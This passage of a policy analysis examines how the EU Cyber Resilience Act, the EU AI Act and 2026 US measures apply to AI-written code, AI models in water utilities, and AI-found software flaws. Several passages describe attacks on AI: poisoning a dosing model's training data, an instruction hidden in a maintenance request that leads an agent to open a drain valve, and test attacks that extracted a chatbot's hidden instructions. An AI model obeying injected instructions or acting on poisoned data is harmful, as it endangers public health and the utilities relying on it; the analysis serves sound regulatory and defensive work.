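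The company must also draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components. It can keep the list private, but a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, may ask to see it. The list only has to cover components that the product uses directly, so it can omit a library inside one of those components. According to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026), AI coding assistants make such lists less complete by adding code and dependencies that never appear in them. A scan of the finished program can find many of the extra dependencies. Copied code is harder to find, because a passage that a model has reproduced from an open-source project has no package name or version number. If someone later finds a flaw in the original, the company can't use the list to find the copy.

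The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Industrial controllers often run for much longer than five years, so their support period should be longer too. Security updates are normally free, and each must remain available for at least ten years.

Before selling the controller, the company assembles a technical file with its risk assessment, a description of how it developed the product, and its test reports. It then assesses whether the product meets the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that it does, and adds the CE marking.

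Market surveillance authorities can demand internal documents, buy products under a cover identity and order recalls. For the most serious breaches, they can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can also act against a product that complies with the Act but still poses both a significant cybersecurity risk and a danger to, say, public health, because EU lawmakers evidently did not assume that a compliant product would always be secure.

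These powers are stronger than those the American health regulators had, but they will achieve little if the authorities don't use them. The Act requires governments to give the authorities enough money and skilled staff, but judging by the American experience, this will be one of the harder duties to enforce.

### Who assesses the product

| Class | Examples | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|
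| Default | Most products, including ordinary industrial controllers | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems, routers, smart door locks | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards or certification; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant processors | An outside body |
| Critical | Smart-meter gateways, smartcards | An outside body, unless the European Commission makes a European certificate compulsory |

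A product's class depends on its core function, so a controller with a built-in firewall stays in the default class. The stricter classes mostly cover products that protect or manage other computers, along with some consumer goods. A smart door lock is therefore in a stricter class than a controller that doses chlorine into a city's water, unless the controller's AI brings it under the AI Act's own procedures. Coding agents are also generally in the default class, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes how their providers would assess themselves against general standards.

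Self-assessment under the Act demands more than signing the American form, because the company must have a technical file that an inspector can ask for. But nobody outside the company has to read the file before the product goes on sale.

For product classes that require an outside assessor, the assessor usually examines the technical file and tests samples of the product's critical parts. The manufacturer chooses the assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in the payment-card scans. The Act partly protects against this by requiring governments to check that assessors are independent and competent, and manufacturers to declare that they have not made the same application to another assessor. But the assessor can't publish its report without the manufacturer's consent, so customers may never find out how thorough the examination was.

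### What applies now, and what is late

Reporting is the first of the manufacturer's duties to take effect. Reports go to both ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national incident response team. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed in September that the platform was running. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (ENISA, 2026) gives the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available.

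Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month after the second notification. These incidents include attacks on the manufacturer's own systems that could put malicious code into a product. The 2025 attack on Amazon's coding assistant would very likely qualify today. But manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that a researcher or an AI tool finds unless there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it.

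It is too early to tell how well reporting works. The Commission's review of the platform and ENISA's first report on trends are not due until September 2028. One worry is that the platform will collect details of unfixed flaws, which would make it a valuable target for attackers. The Act requires ENISA to protect this information, and a national team can delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances.

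The reporting duty covers products placed on the market before 11 December 2027. The other requirements apply to those products only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A waterworks can therefore keep running an old controller that meets none of the other requirements, but a new unit of the same model sold after that date must comply.

The technical standards are less advanced. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first one appeared on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation. The first standard sets out general principles for managing security from design to the end of a product's life, and standards for particular products will follow. A manufacturer that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply, but only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to that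 standard.

Delays to the standards would be most serious for products in class I. If the standard for password managers is not ready in time, their makers will need outside assessors, and there may not be enough of them. Money and time can solve this problem, and the Commission can write its own specifications if the standards bodies are too slow.

### Does it matter who wrote the code?

The Act's definitions and duties do not depend on who or what wrote the code. The European Commission's July 2026 announcement of non-binding guidance, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, lists the questions companies had asked most often, and AI-written code is not among them.

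Regulators have good reason to ignore whether a person or a model wrote the code. An unprotected login page is equally exploitable either way. If AI-written code carried extra duties, a manufacturer could avoid them by putting an engineer's name on it, and Sandelin's argument implies that an inspector could not tell from the code alone. Under a product rule, the manufacturer is responsible in both cases and cannot blame its coding tool. Such a rule also covers malicious human programmers and does not need rewriting whenever models improve.

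This argument is strongest for properties that a tester can observe in the finished product, such as whether it encrypts logins or accepts unsigned updates. But much of the manufacturer's evidence is the technical file's description of how the company designed and reviewed the product and how it handles vulnerabilities. AI can change how strong that evidence is.

Suppose the file states that a second engineer reviews every change. That was useful evidence when the team wrote 300 lines a day. If its agents now write 10,000, the statement may still be true, but the engineer can hardly be reading them as carefully. Test reports can also lose value if AI-written tests share the program's mistakes, as they did in the study by Kim and colleagues.

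The Act is also hard to apply to software that changes quickly, because the manufacturer must verify conformity again after each "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects compliance with the required security properties or alters the product's intended purpose. Security fixes usually don't count, but new features can, for example when they add an input that an attacker could misuse. A company that releases new features twice a year can verify conformity each time, but one whose agents release them daily must decide every day whether the changes are substantial, and it has a strong incentive to decide that they aren't. Replacing the language model inside a product is particularly hard to classify, since the product's behaviour may change while the rest of its code stays the same. The Act contains no example of this case.

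Whether AI wrote the code affects how far an inspector should trust the technical file, though it does not change the manufacturer's duty. The Act requires "effective and regular tests and reviews", and a company that cannot test and review code as fast as its AI agents write it is not meeting that requirement, whatever is in its file. To make this easier to detect, the Commission could use its power to add items to the technical file as technology changes, and require manufacturers to record how they used AI and who checked the results. Such records would depend on coding tools that log what they generate, but they would show an inspector where to look.

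### High-risk AI and Article 12

The Cyber Resilience Act has one article specifically about AI, Article 12. It applies to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as a safety component in the water supply (a part whose failure endangers health, safety or property). Article 15 of the AI Act requires these systems to be secure. Under Article 12, a system counts as meeting that requirement if it has the security properties the Cyber Resilience Act requires, its manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as that Act requires, and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes this as compliance with one law substituting for compliance with the other.

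The AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers the Cyber Resilience Act as well, but the European Union added an exception to avoid weakening the checks on important and critical products. If the AI Act would let the manufacturer assess such a product itself but the Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside body, that body must still assess the product's cybersecurity. Article 15 of the AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements only for high-risk AI, but Ludvigsen points out that the Cyber Resilience Act sets a minimum level of security for products generally.

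Article 12 does not cover accuracy or robustness, which remain matters for the AI Act. It is less clear whether it covers the manipulation of training data, known as data poisoning. According to the preamble, the risk assessment for a high-risk system should consider data poisoning, but the list of 13 security properties does not mention it. The closest item is a duty to protect data, commands and programs from unauthorised manipulation. That duty fits the data inside a controller much better than records that another company collected before the controller existed.

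An attacker could alter old sensor records so that the dosing model learns to add too little disinfectant during one rare pattern of flow. The finished controller could still have strong logins, encrypted connections and a complete bill of materials, and it would appear to have all 13 properties. A strict authority could still object that the declaration does not demonstrate the protection Article 15 requires. The EU could strengthen that objection by adding training data to the list or to a technical standard, but it would be harder to specify what evidence the manufacturer should then provide. The company can record where its data came from and restrict who may edit it, but thousands of tests on the model could miss the fault if none included that pattern of flow.

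## The EU AI Act: regulating the use

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to connected products whatever their purpose. Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a company's duties depend mainly on what its product is for. A company that sells a language model for drafting newsletters has few duties, but it would have many if it sold the same model for judging people's creditworthiness.

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as selling a system meant to generate sexual images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight and security. Companies whose systems generate images or text must mark the output as artificial. Most other AI is subject to few requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must follow a separate set of rules. The Act does not cover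 AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Act's cybersecurity requirements for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, so how much the Act helps a waterworks depends on how the software there is classified.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Only an "AI system" can be high-risk under the Act. The Act defines this as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. A program that starts a pump whenever the tank is half empty is not an AI system, because it does not infer anything.

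AI can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first is by being a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or being such a product itself, where EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas from biometrics to the courts. For a waterworks, the relevant Annex III entry is usually critical infrastructure, which covers AI "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

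Legislators rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026 because they thought the old one could make too many systems high-risk. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or user assistance does not qualify, unless its failure "would endanger health and safety". A vendor therefore can't avoid the definition just by calling its product an optimiser.

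The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, are narrower. They count only AI that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and only if a national government has identified the operator as critical under a separate directive on resilience. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls this "a narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

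Recital 55 of the Act's preamble also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task (such as sorting documents into categories), improves finished human work, spots departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else makes. These exemptions don't cover AI that profiles people, and the European Commission wants companies to read them narrowly. A vendor can't qualify by adding a person who approves each output, or by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts.

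The provider classifies the system. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A national authority may later disagree with the classification. A provider that relies on an exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. But a provider that decides its product is not a safety component does not have to register it, so an authority may never know to check that decision.

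### Four systems at one waterworks

Suppose a water utility has four pieces of software. AI wrote the program in its pump controller, but the program contains no model. A machine-learning model sets the water pressure. Another model monitors the network for intruders. Staff use a language-model agent to edit configuration files.

| System | Likely classification | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written pump controller | Not an AI system, so outside the high-risk rules | Fairly high |
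| Pressure model | High-risk, if the utility is a designated critical entity | Moderate |
| Intrusion detector | Not high-risk | High, if it cannot act on the plant |
| Configuration agent | Depends on how the vendor presents it and which files it edits | Low |

The pump controller is probably not an AI system under the Act, because it follows fixed rules and the Act's definition concerns how a system works once it is running. One could argue otherwise, because the preamble's exclusion for ordinary software refers to rules that natural persons alone have defined, and a model defined these. The answer could change if the controller also calculated efficient pump schedules, since the Omnibus includes search and optimisation in its list of AI types. The coding assistant that wrote the rules is an AI system, but writing controller code is not a listed use.

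The pressure model is an AI system, and the Commission's own examples of high-risk AI include a pressure sensor in a water-monitoring system. Even if the model is meant only to save energy, its failure could endanger health, because excess pressure can burst a main and low pressure can let contaminated groundwater in through leaks. Wen and colleagues' energy-saving design broke the minimum-pressure limit in simulation. The risk to health should be enough under the amended definition.

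The vendor has a better argument if independent relief valves and alarms would prevent the harm, because the European Commission takes such backups into account. Under the draft guidelines, the same model is not high-risk if the government has not designated the utility as critical, even though bad water would make the utility's customers just as ill. A vendor may not know which of its customers are designated, since that information can be confidential. The Commission suggests that a utility ask for a compliant product in its purchasing terms without saying why.

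The intrusion detector is the easiest to classify. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a Commission page of examples, excludes a tool that looks for cyber threats on electricity grids' communication networks and operates separately from the systems that control the grid. A detector that could also shut down a pump in response to a suspected attack would be doing more than cybersecurity, and its false alarms could cut off the water. Leaving ordinary detectors out is defensible because defenders need to update them quickly, but it means the Act sets no security requirements for the AI meant to detect an attack on the pressure model.

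The agent is the hardest to classify. Its classification depends on its intended purpose, as shown by the vendor's instructions, contracts and advertising. If these present the agent as useful for almost anything, the European Commission treats high-risk uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, at least where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The vendor cannot avoid this by excluding those uses in its terms of service if its advertising promotes them.

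The remaining question is whether editing a file makes the agent a safety component. It clearly doesn't when the file controls an office printer. If the file contains the maximum pressure for a pump, the draft guidelines suggest that the agent is not a safety component, because it protects nothing. The amended Act suggests that it is one, because a wrong number could burst a main. The second reading is probably stronger, because only the Act is binding. None of the Commission's infrastructure examples describes an agent that changes settings.

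Some of the AI Act Service Desk's examples are surprising. It classes a real-time translation tool for public transport staff as high-risk, but not a system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid. The Service Desk accepts that a malfunction in the forecasting system could affect the grid's stability and lead to supply faults, but reasons that the system has no direct link to the harm. Detecting anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies to inform a decision. One product could easily fit both descriptions.

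At the waterworks, likewise, a model that only reads a pressure gauge can be high-risk, while a badly tested program that runs the pumps isn't covered because it contains no model. Clearer examples would help with some of this, and legislators could drop the condition about designated operators. The agent is a deeper problem for a rule based on use. It may rename log files one day and change a pressure limit the next, so its use isn't fixed when the vendor sells it.

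### What Article 15 requires

If the pressure model is high-risk, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The vendor must choose suitable accuracy metrics and state the results in the instructions. To be robust, the model must cope with errors and faults, such as a broken flow meter, perhaps by switching to a backup or a safe fixed pressure. A model that keeps learning from its own results must also be protected against feedback loops, in which its mistakes become training data.

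Article 15's cybersecurity requirements say the system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. They cover attacks specific to AI, including poisoning training data, tampering with pre-trained components, and crafting inputs to make a model make mistakes. The article does not mention prompt injection, but it fits the last description well. These requirements are more detailed than the Cyber Resilience Act's, although compliance with that Act can substitute for them.

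Ludvigsen objects that "appropriate" is a weaker standard than "state of the art", the goal in EU rules for infrastructure operators. This is a fair objection to the wording of Article 15, but the Act's Article 8 requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in meeting all the high-risk requirements, so they could not defend a method that everyone else had abandoned.

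A bigger weakness is that the vendor does its own checking. Article 9 requires tests against measures and thresholds defined in advance, but the vendor defines them. For infrastructure AI on the Annex III list, the vendor also carries out the conformity assessment, since biometric systems are the only listed uses that can require an outside body. The vendor of the pressure model therefore decides whether the rules apply, sets the thresholds and judges whether the model meets them. An authority can ask for the documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

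### Passing duties down the chain

The agent involves three organisations: the developer of the language model, the firm that turned the model into an agent, and the utility. If the agent is high-risk, the firm that built it is the provider and is responsible for the whole system under Article 15, including the behaviour of a model it did not train. The utility is the deployer and has lighter duties, mainly to follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the agent and watch for problems.

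The model's developer has separate duties to document the model for firms that build on it and to publish a summary of its training data. Article 25 also requires the developer and the builder to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the builder will get. This applies to other suppliers too, except those that offer free open-source components other than general-purpose models. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching these duties. Without them, a small firm would have little chance of getting test results out of a large AI developer.

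The utility, as a deployer, can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the vendor sold the agent for office work and the utility connects it to the pump controllers, the utility may have all of a provider's duties. The original vendor must normally help by handing over documentation, explaining known failures and allowing tests. But under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, it has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one.

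It would be unfair to make a vendor support a use it had ruled out, but the utility then has the most duties when it has the least information. A cautious utility would not connect the agent to the controllers at all, and discouraging that connection may be the rule's main benefit.

Utilities that build their own AI are also providers, because the Act covers systems that an organisation puts into service for its own use. A pressure model built in-house therefore falls under the AI Act, although the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover it.

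### Can anyone measure compliance?

The high-risk requirements fit a pressure model fairly well, because it predicts a number that an engineer can compare with what happened. They are harder to apply to language models. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) argues that the drafters had predictive AI in mind, and identifies seven gaps that appear when a company applies Articles 8 to 15 to AI that generates text.

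| Gap | Duty affected | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Varying outputs | Data governance | The same question can get different answers, partly because the system may retrieve different documents |
| Training-data records | Documentation | The builder sees only a summary of the model's training data, and the documents it retrieves may change daily |
| Continuous conformity | Risk management | A new prompt or document can change behaviour without clearly requiring a fresh assessment |
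| Oversight at speed | Human oversight | An agent can act before a person has time to step in |
| Open-ended robustness | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "Appropriate" supplies no number, and there is no fixed set of right answers |
| Emergent capabilities | Risk management | Nobody can list the risks of an ability that nobody foresaw |
| Fairness of generated text | Data governance | Bias may lie in tone or emphasis rather than in a decision |

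Paul and Nandy propose 43 automatic checks that run before, during and after each release of a system. For robustness, they have the provider declare a pass mark and the reasons for it:

*pass mark = max(floor, documented score − tolerated drop)*

The floor comes from a published benchmark or, later, an official standard. In an invented example, the floor is 90 percent, and a vendor documents that its agent resists 96 percent of test injections. The vendor allows a drop of 4 points, so the pass mark is 92 percent. If the vendor had documented only 91 percent, the pass mark would have been 90, so a vendor that claims less gets an easier test. An agent that just reaches 92 percent still obeys 8 of every 100 test injections, and an attacker can keep sending work orders.

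The formula makes the choice visible, which is better than a vague promise of security. Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two commercial systems, one of them a financial advice chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day. Its operator rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the system, because the model had not changed. After three rebuilds, the rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2 to 7.1 percent. Of 200 test attacks, 23 percent extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8 percent got it to give prohibited advice.

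The automatic checks found the same eight problems as a manual audit of the chatbot, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. This is good evidence that automation saves labour, at least for these systems. The comparison can't reveal problems that both methods missed, and neither system controlled any equipment.

Automation may be necessary anyway. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that people checking by hand cannot keep up with systems that have many parts and change constantly. It proposes that one program inspect an AI system continuously and another repair whatever breaks the rules, ideally without waiting for a person. Continuous inspection would have caught the chatbot's decline early. Automatic repair is a worse idea for a waterworks, where an untested change to the pressure model could do more harm than the breach it was meant to fix.

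Marino and Lane also point out that an inspecting program needs truthful information from suppliers. When confidentiality prevents direct access, verifying that information remotely is an open research problem. A written agreement under Article 25 entitles the agent's builder to answers from the model's developer, but the builder may have no way to confirm them.

People usually reply that standards and guidelines will fill these gaps. Paul and Nandy largely agree, and designed their checks so that official methods and thresholds can replace their own. The reply is convincing for several of the gaps. A standard could require a new assessment whenever a vendor replaces a prompt or a document collection. It could specify what the builder must record about retrieved documents. It could also require a person to approve any irreversible action before an agent takes it, which would slow the agent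 down but would work.

The reply is weaker for robustness and emergent capabilities. A standard can name a set of attacks and a pass mark, which would settle what "appropriate" means, but passing would reveal little about how a system handles other attacks. A standard also cannot list the risks of abilities that developers have not discovered, though it can require them to keep looking after release.

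### The delay and its side effects

The standards are late, and the rules that depend on them have been postponed. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They said that standards, specifications and guidance were not ready, that countries had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, and that compliance would have been much more expensive without the delay. The Commission was due to issue its guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 but published only a draft, on 19 May.

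The explanation is reasonable, because a vendor that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what compliance required, and some countries might have had nobody to check its work. But extra time helps only if the missing documents are published, and the Omnibus does not make the new dates depend on their publication.

The transition rules also weaken the requirements for years after they take effect. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exception covers the whole model line, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit of its pressure model in November 2027 can go on selling identical units to private utilities without meeting the high-risk requirements. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act's rule for new units, this exception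 gives the vendor a reason to avoid a significant redesign, even one that would improve security.

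## Infrastructure operators and the 2026 US response to AI-found flaws

While the EU was postponing its rules for high-risk AI, infrastructure operators had a more immediate problem. AI models could now find flaws in ordinary software faster than people could repair them, and attackers could use such models too. In June 2026 the US government responded with an executive order and a directive on repairs, and a senator introduced a bill. Only the directive sets repair deadlines, and it applies to federal agencies, not to operators such as waterworks.

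### More flaws than people could fix

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that defenders could use its model Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. About 50 partners searched their own software with it. In a month they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model could also exploit flaws. For example, it devised an attack on wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, that would have let a criminal forge security certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

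Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The numbers fell steeply between discovery and repair.

| Open-source flaws, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

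The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive reports directly. The number of patches is low partly because many reports were only weeks old, and the industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. Anthropic also thinks it missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly.

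These are a company's figures about its own product. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected to Anthropic withholding the details. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies, though it still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that few of the flaws have been repaired.

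Organisations with paid engineers coped better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Companies using Anthropic's commercial security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who may have to agree on a repair that won't break thousands of other people's programs.

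An outside audit in 2024 found signs of a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, but the project took no action, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Its small security team worried that each possible fix would break existing software or create a new weakness, and work stopped and restarted for months. A review by AI companies in August 2026 drew serious attention to this flaw and a second one. When PHP released its security update on 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

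A patch protects a system only once the operator installs it. Until then, it helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to do this. Operators were slow to install patches even before Mythos. The security vendor Tenable, citing Verizon's annual breach report, says organisations fully repaired 26 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

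### Who must act, and who may

| Measure | Who must act | Who is only invited | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | AI developers, infrastructure operators | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse, "Gold Eagle" | The agencies that set it up | AI developers, infrastructure operators | Launched 14 July 2026 |
| CISA directive BOD 26-04 | Federal civilian agencies | Everyone else | Issued 10 June 2026; agencies have until 7 December to adopt its deadlines |
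| Senator Warner's bill | CISA and other agencies responsible for a sector | Industry, as a partner in planning | Introduced 10 June 2026 |

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to strengthen their own defences and help others do so. It directed CISA to give operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities easier access to security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out using this arrangement to require licences for new models.

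The order also created the clearinghouse. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA were to work with industry volunteers to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real, and decide which to repair first. This is a sensible response to the Glasswing figures. If five companies scan the same library with similar models, its maintainers may get five reports of one flaw, and a clearinghouse could combine them.

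But the clearinghouse cannot order anyone to write or install a patch. When the clearinghouse launched, the administration had not announced which agency would run it day to day or how its list of unrepaired flaws would be protected (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, though they expected some help with deciding what to patch first.

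BOD 26-04 has more force. A Binding Operational Directive is a compulsory instruction from CISA to federal civilian agencies. It does not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of each repair on four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the vulnerable machine?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
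- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give partial or total control of the machine?

Deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, though some low-risk flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. An agency has three days if the machine is exposed, the flaw is in the catalogue, and an automated attack would give total control. It must also check whether someone has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance says staff should identify an affected system within 2 hours of the flaw entering the catalogue, save evidence from its memory and patch it within 24 hours, and finish a report within 72 hours.

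The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the directive does not cover flaws that have no patch, or attacks that begin before CISA has catalogued the flaw. Both gaps matter for AI. Three of the four questions depend on a flaw having an entry in the public numbering system for vulnerabilities. A specific mistake in an AI product can get a number, but a poisoned dosing model at one plant probably never will. Language models' general weakness to prompt injection has no patch.

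The directive reaches some private companies indirectly. Agencies must review their contracts with firms that run systems for them, and FedRAMP (2026) is making matching rules compulsory for cloud services by 7 December. An ordinary water utility has no such contract because it sells nothing to the federal government. CISA "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to adopt the same practices, AFCEA reported, but a utility can decline.

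In the PHP emergency, CISA gave federal agencies until Thursday 29 October to deal with the flaws, DiMolfetta (2026) reported two days earlier in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. A utility whose customers paid their bills through a PHP website had no deadline for dealing with the same flaws.

Senator Warner's bill covers all 16 US critical infrastructure sectors, but it would not impose these deadlines on them. According to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (2026), CISA, working with the other responsible agencies, would have nine months to update each sector's security plan and would then revise it every two years. Each plan would have to consider threats such as AI-assisted attacks and weaknesses in the AI supply chain. A presidential memorandum already requires updates every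 two years, yet some sectors' plans are more than a decade old. A law would make the updates harder to neglect, but it would not require a utility to install anything.

### How large is an operator?

If Congress wanted to extend repair deadlines to operators, it would have to define which operators are covered. Two laws illustrate the difficulty. The EU's NIS 2 directive requires operators in listed sectors, including drinking water, to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) mainly concerns reporting.

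NIS 2 generally applies to organisations that are at least medium-sized, meaning they have 50 or more staff, or an annual turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. A water company with 45 staff and a turnover of €8 million is normally outside the directive, even if it supplies a whole town. The directive also covers smaller operators that are a country's only provider of an essential service, or whose failure could significantly affect public safety or health. Governments can use these exceptions to include such a company, but only if someone recognises its importance.

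Staff numbers are an especially poor guide when AI does the work. A utility that automates its pumping and lays off 10 of its 55 employees could drop below the threshold just as it becomes more dependent on software.

CIRCIA left the definition to CISA, which proposed one in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for a final rule. Under the proposal, an organisation in a critical sector must report if it is larger than the official size limit for a small business in its industry or meets a separate test for its sector. For water, the test is serving more than 3,300 people. The number of people served is a better measure than staff numbers because those are the people who would be harmed. The test still leaves out most American water systems, although these serve only a small share of the population.

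The rules have to exempt some small operators, since a village waterworks with two part-time employees cannot prepare a forensic report in 72 hours. But if thousands of small utilities use the same controller, an AI agent can try the same attack on all of them with little extra effort. Small operators are usually exempted because each can do only limited harm, and this reason is weaker when one attacker can reach many at once. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids the problem for the controller itself by putting the duty on its manufacturer, but this doesn't cover how each utility has installed it.

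### Is a poisoned model an incident?

NIS 2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that depend on computer systems. An operator must report an incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage. CIRCIA is narrower, because someone must actually have put information or a system in jeopardy without lawful authority. Under CISA's proposal, the result must also be substantial, such as a serious effect on the safety of operations or an interruption of service. Unauthorised access through a compromised supplier also counts.

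Both definitions cover some cases of data poisoning, though neither mentions it. An intruder who corrupts a dosing model by altering the sensor records on a utility's server has compromised the integrity of data. Under NIS 2, the utility would probably have to report this even if it discovered the change before any dose was wrong, because the change could have harmed people. Under the CIRCIA proposal, it might not have to report it unless the loss of integrity was itself substantial.

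It is less clear how these rules apply if the model was already poisoned when the utility received it. An attacker could publish false data on an open website, and a vendor could train a model on it, without anyone breaking into the utility or the vendor. If the model later endangers the water supply, the harm would very likely qualify under NIS 2. A lawyer could argue that it does not qualify under CIRCIA, since the attacker only posted material in public and the vendor chose to use it. The opposite argument is that the attacker deliberately jeopardized the utility's system and had no right to, which seems to me to fit the law's purpose better than its wording.

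Prompt injection raises the same issue. Someone who hides an instruction in a maintenance request may be authorized to submit such requests. If the utility's AI agent follows the instruction and opens a drain valve, the effect on operations should make the event reportable under both laws. If an operator stops the agent in time, NIS 2 treats the event as a near miss, which the utility may report voluntarily.

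CISA could resolve most of this by listing manipulated training data and manipulated AI agents as examples in its rule. The reporting period is a harder problem because it begins only when an operator knows or reasonably believes that an incident has happened. When a dosing model gives a bad answer, the utility's engineers will first suspect a faulty sensor or ordinary inaccuracy, and they will usually be right. They would need the training records to distinguish sabotage from a mistake, but the vendor may hold those records, and even they might not be enough. NIS 2 is more useful here because its definition of an incident does not require an attacker, so an operator can report the failure before it knows the cause.

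### Should AI be a sector of its own?

Some proposals would go further and designate the AI industry itself as a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. The argument is that many operators now rely on a few models, so a stolen or altered model, or a long outage at one developer, could affect hospitals, banks and utilities on the same day, and no single sector's plan would cover it. Designation would make one federal agency responsible for the industry and create a council through which companies could share warnings. It would also make clear that CIRCIA covers AI developers.

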